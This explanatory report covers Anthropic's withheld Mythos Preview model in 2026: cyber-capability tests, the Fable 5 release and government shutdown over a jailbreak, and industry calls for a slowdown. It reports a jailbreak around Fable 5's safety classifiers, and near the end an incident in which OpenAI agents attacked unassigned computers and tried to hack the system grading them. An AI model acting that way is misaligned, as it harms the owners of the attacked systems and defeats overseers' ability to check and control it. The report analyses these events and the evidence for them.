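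This was far better evidence than OpenAI had when it withheld GPT-2 in 2019. It came from a body that sold no AI models and published failures alongside successes. It did not confirm the whole danger claim, since a model that can take over an undefended practice network might be caught within minutes by a bank's security staff. But small companies, hospitals and councils often have poor defences and would be the likely victims if such a model were available to everyone.

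### Two versions with one name

A few weeks later, some people argued that OpenAI's new GPT-5.5 was as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, yet OpenAI had released it without a catastrophe. Others replied that Mythos Preview was clearly ahead. Both groups could cite real test results because they were often discussing different models without realising it.

Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and a later checkpoint can be much more capable than an earlier one. AISI first tested an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview. Anthropic then supplied a newer one, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the results for that checkpoint and for GPT-5.5.

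| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

The early version of Claude Mythos Preview performed no differently from GPT-5.5, which supports sceptics, but the newer version did much better, which supports Anthropic's defenders. The newer version is the relevant one for judging Anthropic's decision because the organisations in Project Glasswing had it. With only ten attempts, however, chance alone could produce a gap between three successes and six.

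Many of the older tests also could not show a difference. Mythos Preview solved every task that Anthropic used from a public set of 40 hacking exercises, so even a better model could not have scored higher. AISI had a similar problem with its longest tasks. In February it had estimated that the length of hacking task a model could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both far exceeded that trend, but AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all of them every time.

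Anthropic could have avoided much of this confusion by giving the versions separate names and stating which one each outside body had tested. The system card mentioned that some testers had used an early snapshot, but hardly anyone who later saw a chart labelled "Mythos Preview" would have known that.

Anthropic had predicted that others would soon have similar abilities, and by May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the early version of Mythos Preview. The restriction could therefore keep such abilities scarce only briefly. No catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's release, which is some evidence against the most alarming predictions but limited evidence about the stronger model that Anthropic withheld.

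### Ahead at exploiting, unclear at finding

On 11 June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, the fullest review of the public evidence. It combined about 15 sets of hacking tests, most of which measure exploit development, into one index and compared each model's score with the trend since early 2025. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

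At the earlier pace of progress, a model this good at exploiting flaws would have arrived around November 2026 instead of April. The width of the interval matters because three months ahead would be a good result for a new model, while 13 would be extraordinary. Epoch AI also relied partly on Anthropic's evidence. Much of the improvement came from four sets of tests, and Anthropic had designed one of them and reported the score itself. But AISI had run another, and the results pointed in the same direction. This part of Anthropic's claim has held up well.

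Epoch AI could not reach the same conclusion about finding vulnerabilities. It counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations had recorded publicly, and the total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Partners also praised the model. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered it as good as elite security researchers, although it found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said that the latest models had done the equivalent of a year's testing in less than three weeks. Praise is easier to fake than a recorded vulnerability, though, and some partners had a reason to be positive, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sold access to Mythos Preview through their own services.

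However, spending on the search rose at the same time. Anthropic was providing up to $100 million in free use, and OpenAI had started a similar programme. An organisation that searches ten times as much code will find more flaws even with last year's model. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give an old model and a new one the same budget and software, then count the confirmed flaws each finds.

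Carlini and colleagues came closest to doing this. They ran three models once on each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source software. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes of the two mildest kinds, compared with roughly 250 to 275 for each of the older models. It also gained full control of ten programs, while the older models gained full control of none. This suggests a real improvement in finding flaws, but Anthropic ran the test itself, and Mythos Preview had a larger budget for the same number of runs because it costs several times as much to use.

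The best-known evidence against the danger claim came from the curl project. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote on his blog, daniel.haxx.se (2026), that someone with access to Mythos Preview had offered to scan the code and he had accepted. Epoch AI reports that the model found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Stenberg saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools had.

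This was an unusually hard test. Curl is one of the most heavily checked programs, and several AI tools, including AISLE's and OpenAI's, had already scanned it. If those tools had found nearly everything, even a perfect model would have had little left to report. The result is good evidence that earlier AI tools were already effective when people used them thoroughly, but weaker evidence about the many programs that nobody had scanned. A hospital's scheduling software, for example, has probably not been checked as heavily.

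Epoch AI thought that Mythos Preview's practical advantage in this area was mostly in telling real flaws from false ones and serious flaws from trivial ones. For a maintainer with a hundred reports to read, that may be more useful than finding flaws that no human or machine has found before. Anthropic had described a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws, but the public evidence clearly supports only the leap in exploiting them.

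### Banks and governments

JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named partners, and its presence helped make the announcement a financial story as well as a technical one. Anthropic had named banking first among the systems that depend on flawed software. It had also been discussing the model's abilities with US officials. Marcus later called these discussions "hushed meetings in Washington" and counted them as part of the publicity. Officials would also have needed such meetings if the danger was real, so the meetings are not evidence of whether the claim was publicity or a real warning.

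The British response is better documented. AISI advised organisations to install security updates regularly, control who has access to their systems, configure them securely and keep full records of activity. This advice was not new and did not depend on Mythos Preview being as dangerous as Anthropic had suggested. AISI expected other models to reach the same level, so it made sense to prepare regardless of which company reached it next. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises on computer security, also published guidance on using AI to find vulnerabilities.

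Banks and governments could respond sensibly without deciding whether to trust Anthropic, because they had access to the model or to people who had tested it, and precautions cost little compared with a successful attack. Ordinary newspaper readers had no such access and could do little about the danger except install updates. To them, an alarming claim about a product that was not for sale, accompanied by a list of famous companies, could easily have sounded like a sales pitch.

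### From restriction to sale

On 9 June, 63 days after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use. The model was in the same class as Mythos Preview, but its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. At the same time, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos 5, which was modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview in the company's own tests.

In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus dropped his earlier praise and argued that Anthropic had frightened the public, watched its valuation rise and then sold the supposedly dangerous product with a few guardrails added. He called the pattern "scare, hype, release" and traced it to GPT-2, whose announcement three of Anthropic's founders had signed.

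The release is consistent with what Anthropic wrote in April. The company had said that it wanted to offer models of this class once it had suitable safeguards, and that it would test new safeguards on a less dangerous model first. The system card outlined a public version that would block requests with almost no innocent purpose, such as creating a computer worm, and most requests for help with developing exploits. Project Glasswing's partners had no such blocks because their defensive work required those abilities.

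Marcus has a stronger case about the message that reached the public. "Too dangerous to release" suggests a lasting property of the model, but Anthropic meant that it was too dangerous to release without safeguards the company did not yet have. People who hear the first meaning and then see a similar model on sale two months later will naturally conclude that somebody was exaggerating. Anthropic could have reduced this risk by stating in April which test results would allow a general release. It gave a goal but no measurable standard, so outsiders could not tell in June whether the safeguards had met one or the company had simply become impatient to sell.

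The timing of the June release was also a problem. Anthropic had justified the restriction partly as a way to give defenders time to repair the most important systems before similar models became widely available. At the time of the announcement, over 99% of the flaws were unrepaired, and Anthropic's disclosure rules allowed details of a flaw reported that day to remain secret until 20 August, well after the June release. Defenders had made progress, as the rise in recorded vulnerabilities shows, but Anthropic was relying mainly on its safeguards to protect whatever they had not yet fixed. Whether the release was consistent with the warning therefore depends on how well those safeguards worked. That question became urgent when the US government ordered Fable 5 offline three days after the release.

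The most serious claim in the April warning, that general access to an unrestricted model could cause severe harm, remains untested because Anthropic never gave the public that access. Epoch AI judged that if the model were widely available, organisations would probably have to fix flaws much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks. This forecast, based on measured abilities, is more modest than the panic Marcus mocked.

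Anthropic continued to use restricted access after Fable 5. It had introduced the measure for a single model, but by October it was regularly selling several models this way. That month it expanded a programme that gives security professionals its strongest models with fewer blocks, in three tiers according to their work, and moved Project Glasswing's members into one of the tiers.

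## Claude Fable 5 in June 2026: a released model taken offline by government order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with what it called the strongest safeguards it had ever applied. Three days later, on the evening of 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using it. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreigners, so it switched the model off for everyone. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) calls this the first time the government had explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model.

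The order also covered Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. The dispute was mostly about whether Fable's safeguards held. If they failed, any customer might be able to use the kind of hacking skills that had led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview in April.

### A week-old order on vetting

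On 2 June, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on how the government would examine new models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). In its opening section, he promised not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". He told federal agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government their most advanced models before release. Developers and officials would also choose trusted partners to receive early access.

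Trump had nearly signed a similar order in May but postponed it after the White House had invited AI executives, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. He said he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before other partners received it, and some in the industry had pushed for 14 days. The signed order allowed up to 30 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). It also explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing or clearance, which R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* later cited in criticizing the administration.

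Nobody could have completed a 30-day review between 2 June and 9 June, and agencies had only just received instructions to design the scheme. Several sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said officials nevertheless regarded Fable 5 as the scheme's first test case and had told Anthropic so. Officials later accused the company of failing to "honor" the order.

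Anthropic replied that the US government, AISI and private organisations had helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. A source close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government the launch date several times and that nobody objected. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic also said it had explicit approval. That is a much stronger claim than a lack of objection, and a dated approval would have settled much of the dispute.

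### From a phone call to a shutdown

Anthropic and the Trump administration were already on bad terms. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company would let the Pentagon use them for "any lawful purpose" only with exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then named Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label no American company had received before, and Anthropic challenged it in court.

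Relations improved in the spring, when the two sides worked together on access to Mythos Preview, but they then fell out over who should have it. Herrera and Nolan, drawing partly on the Washington Post, report that officials approved a list of 111 organisations and later learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. Even so, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched.

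In the week of the launch, Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) notes that Bessent did not directly oversee AI testing, but he had led the response to Mythos because of the threat to banks. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading companies' models. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so the warning is hard to dismiss as a rival's sabotage. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

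Accounts of Friday differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the government spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1 p.m. in which officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no details. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

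Lutnick's letter restricted only foreigners, but he wanted the models offline for everyone. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called him that night after realising the company would have to take them down, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

### Two readings of the same flaw

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, Anthropic called the flaw a narrow jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards that works only in specific circumstances. The company had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 identified a few minor, known software vulnerabilities. It wrote that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any jailbreak. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

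Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, gave more detail. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models. All eight produced the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models.

Officials described something much worse, telling Fox Business that the workaround opened the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, wrote that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

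| Point in dispute | Anthropic | US officials |
|---|---|---|
| What the jailbreak unlocked | A few minor flaws and one demonstration of an exploit | The full hacking abilities of the Mythos model |
| Whether other models could do the same | Yes, including much weaker ones | Other models did not reach the level of Mythos |
| How the company reacted | It never refused to fix the problem | It dismissed the problem and kept the model on sale |
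| Evidence made public | A summary of its tests and the names of the models it compared | Statements to reporters and on social media, without test results |

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the tasks in Amazon's report were easy. It is weaker evidence about how much the jailbreak could unlock, because a jailbreak used on easy tasks might also work on harder ones. A better test would have used the jailbreak on tasks that Mythos 5 could do but weaker models could not.

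Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who spoke to technical staff involved in the dispute, told Axios that nobody could give Fable 5 the entire core of the Linux operating system and ask it for every security flaw, and that Amazon did not claim otherwise (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026). He said only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration into a fully autonomous attack. His account indirectly supports Anthropic's reading, but other experts could not check it against Amazon's report because Amazon declined to discuss its findings.

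The argument that other models can do the same thing mostly supports treating the models equally. It might mean that Fable 5 was safe enough to sell, or that GPT-5.5 was not. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a weaker Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine" in a demonstration. He thought governments should concentrate on better defences, but someone else could see his demonstration as a reason to restrict more models.

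An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, a small gap in Fable's safeguards matters more than a large gap in a weaker model's, because Fable can do more damage. The position is coherent, but it assumes that an attacker could use the gap to reach Fable's dangerous abilities, and officials published no evidence of this.

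### The security experts' letter

On Sunday 14 June, security specialists published an open letter organised by Stamos that asked Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to reverse the restrictions. The letter had over 40 signatures that evening and more than 100 when SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reported on it. By Tuesday it had nearly 150, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories included Paul Vixie, a prominent computer scientist, and Joe Levy, the chief executive of the security company Sophos.

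They argued that the order took the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". Many of them used other models every day to look for weaknesses in their own systems, the same kind of work that had alarmed the government. They also thought Fable's safeguards were already strict, and wrote that its refusals had amused security professionals on launch day.

The signatories know the subject, but they are also customers who had lost a tool. Most had probably not seen Amazon's report, so their signatures are better evidence of how the order would harm defenders than of how serious the flaw was. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, had read the report because Anthropic shared it with her. She called the reaction "way out of line" with what Amazon's researchers had written, and said the model had done what defenders need it to do. Administration officials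 called her a "radical Democrat", which did not address her point about the report.

Critics also asked whether anyone with technical knowledge had advised Lutnick. Axios reported doubts about how much cybersecurity talent the administration still had after several departures from the White House and the sidelining of the main federal cyber agency. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they asked for the technical evaluations behind the order, which agencies and outside experts had taken part, and whether the department had tested other models to the same standard.

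Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July. He said that the order had not gone through a review by other departments and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). He said it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call." When a member asked whether his own bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models and is also part of the department.

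A US official later told Axios that the government had run its own tests once it was clear the issue needed attention. Less than a day passed between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and the 90-minute deadline. Testers could have reproduced the jailbreak in that time but would have struggled to find out how far it extended.

### Export law as a product recall

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence to export something. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department had regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but none had been nearly as broad. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's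 country, so the letter applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees.

The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June. The letter gave little explanation for the order. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* pointed out that Lutnick cited an "unacceptable risk" that the models would serve military intelligence and did not mention cybersecurity or Amazon. The regulation he cited covers specific countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but he restricted foreigners of every nationality.

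He also relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told the Miami Herald that the department had never used this power before.

The main legal question is whether a foreigner who prompts an AI model and gets an answer has received an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating the answer as an export would stretch the law considerably. Users never see the model's weights or source code, and the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory could ask the model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has often accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the deemed export rule already exempts the machine-readable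 form of ordinary software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein, a law professor writing the day before the letter became public, was more sympathetic to the government. He suggested that individual answers could count as controlled technology if they helped somebody build a cyberweapon. This would justify blocking those answers, but to ban all foreign use the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work, a point the two sides disputed.

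Other lawyers doubted the order for different reasons. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI called it "on very shaky legal ground" and thought it might conflict with constitutional protection for speech, because courts have treated published code as speech. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, wrote that export laws are "not a roving license to ban unsafe products". On 23 June, the company Legion Legaltech sued, arguing that using a model in the cloud is not an export. The government lifted the controls a week later.

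Using export controls also affected how the government could judge the model, because they regulate who may receive a technology and set no standard for how well a chatbot's safeguards must work. Lutnick's letter included no test that Anthropic could pass to get its models back.

### Repairs and restored access

By Sunday 14 June, Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. A US official told Axios that the company wanted to prove it had already fixed the problem, and that CAISI and the NSA found its first changes inadequate. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, writing that "appropriate safeguards are in place" (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to customers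 worldwide the next day.

The main technical change was to Fable's classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic had set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a jailbreak that got past them would usually reach only harmless material. It maintained that Amazon's researchers had reached only such material. The new classifier blocked the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming. Moussouris had warned that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

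Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is hard to reconcile with the official's statement that CAISI had rejected the first changes. Testers could consider the safeguards strong overall and still want a particular gap closed, but both statements are second-hand, and each favored the side that made it.

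### Voluntary vetting after June

The executive order's process remained voluntary, but companies now had a strong reason to follow it. Kessler told the House committee that developers knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process. An official had already told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration. The think tank CEPA concluded that the controls had turned voluntary review into required oversight.

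The government next asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). On 3 July, Axios described the model as on hold while OpenAI had daily technical discussions about its release. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with government testers, and report serious jailbreaks quickly.

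Kessler said he expected more rules on the release of advanced models. He presented the June restrictions as a step towards objective standards, according to *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026). By mid-July, developers still had no published standard to meet. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

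Trump refused British prime minister Keir Starmer's request for an exemption, and Canadian prime minister Mark Carney reportedly warned other leaders about the danger of relying on American models. Ferren argued in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* that decisions to restrict a model should be transparent and consistent, because otherwise allies will not adopt a technology that Washington might withdraw without warning.

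### Measured risk or distrust

Officials talked more freely about Anthropic's conduct than about the flaw. "They screwed us," one told Axios, and another blamed the company's "recklessness". A source familiar with the government's thinking said that if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access, the shutdown "would have never happened".

Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything. But *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Both could be true, since a company can offer to repair a product while refusing to stop selling it. Officials who believed that every hour of access was dangerous would have seen an offer to fix the model without withdrawing it as a refusal.

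Some distrust of Anthropic was relevant to assessing the risk, because its approach relied on the company spotting new jailbreaks and blocking them quickly. An official who expected it to be slow had reason to expect more harm from the same flaw. Other complaints had less to do with safety. One source told Axios that the solution might be an "attitude fix", after which "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic in particular or "extreme national-security hawkery".

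Two facts suggest that officials were also worried about the technology. First, the order covered Mythos 5, whose users already had the stronger abilities with Anthropic's permission, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 cannot explain its inclusion. Suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos would explain it, and *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who gave that as part of the reason. Second, the government also sought limits on GPT-5.6, although its relations with OpenAI were much better. It made a request instead of issuing an order, but OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that refused.

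The end of the dispute does not show which of the two explanations is right, because Anthropic improved both its classifier and its relations with the government in the same two weeks. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, Lutnick praised the "significant progress" in the talks and the company's commitment to work with the government on security assessments in his letter of 26 June. The most likely explanation is that Amazon's finding alarmed officials because they knew what Mythos could do, and that their distrust of Anthropic turned a demand for repairs into a worldwide shutdown.

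The public had little chance to influence the decision, because the government acted within about a day of a private conversation between Jassy and Bessent.

### Believed about the danger, doubted about the safeguards

Critics noticed that Anthropic, a company known for its warnings, was not believed when it said that a model was safe. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) carried a Financial Times analysis of material published that year by Anthropic, OpenAI and their chief executives. About five in every 1,000 of Anthropic's words concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 of OpenAI's. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, said that if a company keeps comparing its product to a weapon, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

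One could reasonably believe Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview and doubt its assurance about Fable 5. The company gave up sales when it restricted Mythos Preview, but it earned money from customers who believed Fable 5 was safe. AISI had also tested Mythos Preview and published the results, so officials did not have to rely on Anthropic to know the danger was real. They had less independent evidence about Fable 5's safeguards, although the government had helped test them.

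Sacks fits this explanation less well. In October 2025, he accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulations that favoured it. By June, he accepted that its technology was dangerous and accused the company of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. The evidence about Mythos gave him a good reason to change his mind about the danger, but both times he assumed that Anthropic was acting in bad faith.

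Anthropic had also promised less than the dispute suggested. At launch, it had said that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible and that people would find some. A narrow jailbreak two days later was therefore consistent with what it had told customers. But the company and the government had not agreed how serious a jailbreak would have to be to justify withdrawing the model, so each applied its own standard afterward.

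On 30 June, Anthropic proposed a jailbreak scoring system that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Assessors would ask how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work is needed to turn it into a real attack, and how easily other people could find it. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first question if Anthropic's tests were right. The company and the officials disagreed most about the second question, and neither had published a test that could settle it.

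Amodei had written earlier in June that the government should have the power to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". In its statement announcing the shutdown, Anthropic again supported such a power but objected that the government had not used a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. People who had read only the company's warnings could easily have thought it was getting what it had asked for.

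## The September 2026 calls for a slowdown: are the warnings a sales pitch?

The dispute over Fable 5 concerned one company's model, but in September 2026 the heads of four competing companies warned that AI in general was becoming dangerous and said its development should slow down. Many people replied that companies hoping to sell shares had an obvious reason to describe their product as powerful enough to end the world.

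In July, some of their senior staff had urged the US government in an open letter to slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, but did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build superintelligence.

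Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting models to behave as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans at "&gt;10% within the next decade" and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he also called the current risks low, but its headline mentions only the 10%. That figure is Hubinger's personal estimate, because there is no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate one.

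On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that gave two reasons for slowing down (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because companies were using it to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of the company's AI agents attacked computers that nobody had told them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

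He proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China.

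Elon Musk of SpaceXAI endorsed the essay within an hour, Sam Altman of OpenAI later that day, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that evening, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic went ahead with its own plans to go public. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reported that the company hoped to raise $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion and might file that week. It did not file until 26 October.

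Olson described the four companies as endorsing a potential pause, and global markets dipped on the Monday. But Amodei had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and Altman expected progress to remain rapid. People who heard that the industry wanted to stop, and then saw it continue, had been misled about what it had proposed.

### Danger as advertising

Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the term criti-hype for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Richard Seymour applies it to Coxon and Hubinger in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He argues that when insiders warn that their work could end humanity, they are also telling people that this work matters more than anything else and deserves a huge share of society's money. He does not accuse either man of lying.

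Seymour also thinks the warnings rest on a confusion about goals. He writes that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. In his view, researchers talk about a model's goals because this helps them predict what it will do, but then treat those goals as real causes that could give rise to others, such as avoiding being switched off. This is a fair objection to predictions that a model will resist shutdown if they rest only on describing it as having a goal. It is less effective against warnings based on what models have done. A faulty thermostat can start a fire without having goals, and OpenAI's agents attacked the wrong computers whether or not "goal" is the right word for what drove them.

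Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, makes a version of the argument that doesn't depend on a theory of machine minds. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026), he writes that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", whatever the speaker intended. An investor who hears that AI could destroy civilisation may conclude that it can also do office work.

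His own research doesn't fit this view well. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes of efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. In some, people used AI to organise a book club or write a child's fan letter. If warnings of extinction helped sell software, companies would presumably have hinted at the danger in these commercials. The warnings may be aimed at investors instead, but investors reacted to the September warnings by selling. Investment grew by hundreds of billions of dollars after an open letter called for a pause in March 2023, but the models also improved enormously in those years, which gave investors a better reason to buy.

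*Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta both opposed a coordinated slowdown. Huang said that market forces made new laws unnecessary. Nvidia profits from nearly everybody's enthusiasm for AI, so if warnings of extinction were good advertising for the industry, Huang would have as much reason as anyone to issue them.

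Uljan Sharka, the head of the European AI company Domyn, made the bluntest accusation. He told VandeHei (2026, *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*) that the warnings were "a big lie" designed to prop up valuations, and that the technology had reached a plateau. The tests of Claude Mythos Preview described earlier contradict his claim of a plateau. Domyn also competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, so Sharka's motives deserve the same scrutiny as theirs.

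People often ask why anyone who believed these warnings would keep building AI. The usual answer, as Seymour describes it, is that somebody less careful will build it otherwise. Suppose a researcher thinks the chance of catastrophe is 15% if only careless companies build advanced AI, and 10% if a careful one joins them. That researcher could sincerely fear AI and still work on it. But every company can believe it is the careful one, and each new competitor may speed up the race and raise both probabilities. Hubinger decided this reasoning was good enough to continue, though Coxon no longer accepted it.

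### Distraction from present harms

Other critics worry less that the warnings are a sales pitch than that they draw attention away from other problems. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic argues that people can already see the damage AI is doing. Marcetic adds that exaggerating AI's abilities encourages its use in war and health care before it is ready, and makes people who don't know the technology more likely to accept its mistakes. On this view, talk of superintelligence could itself cause harm now, for example by leading a nurse to trust an AI system's wrong answer. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) makes the more political argument that the threat of apocalypse misdirects both opposition and regulation.

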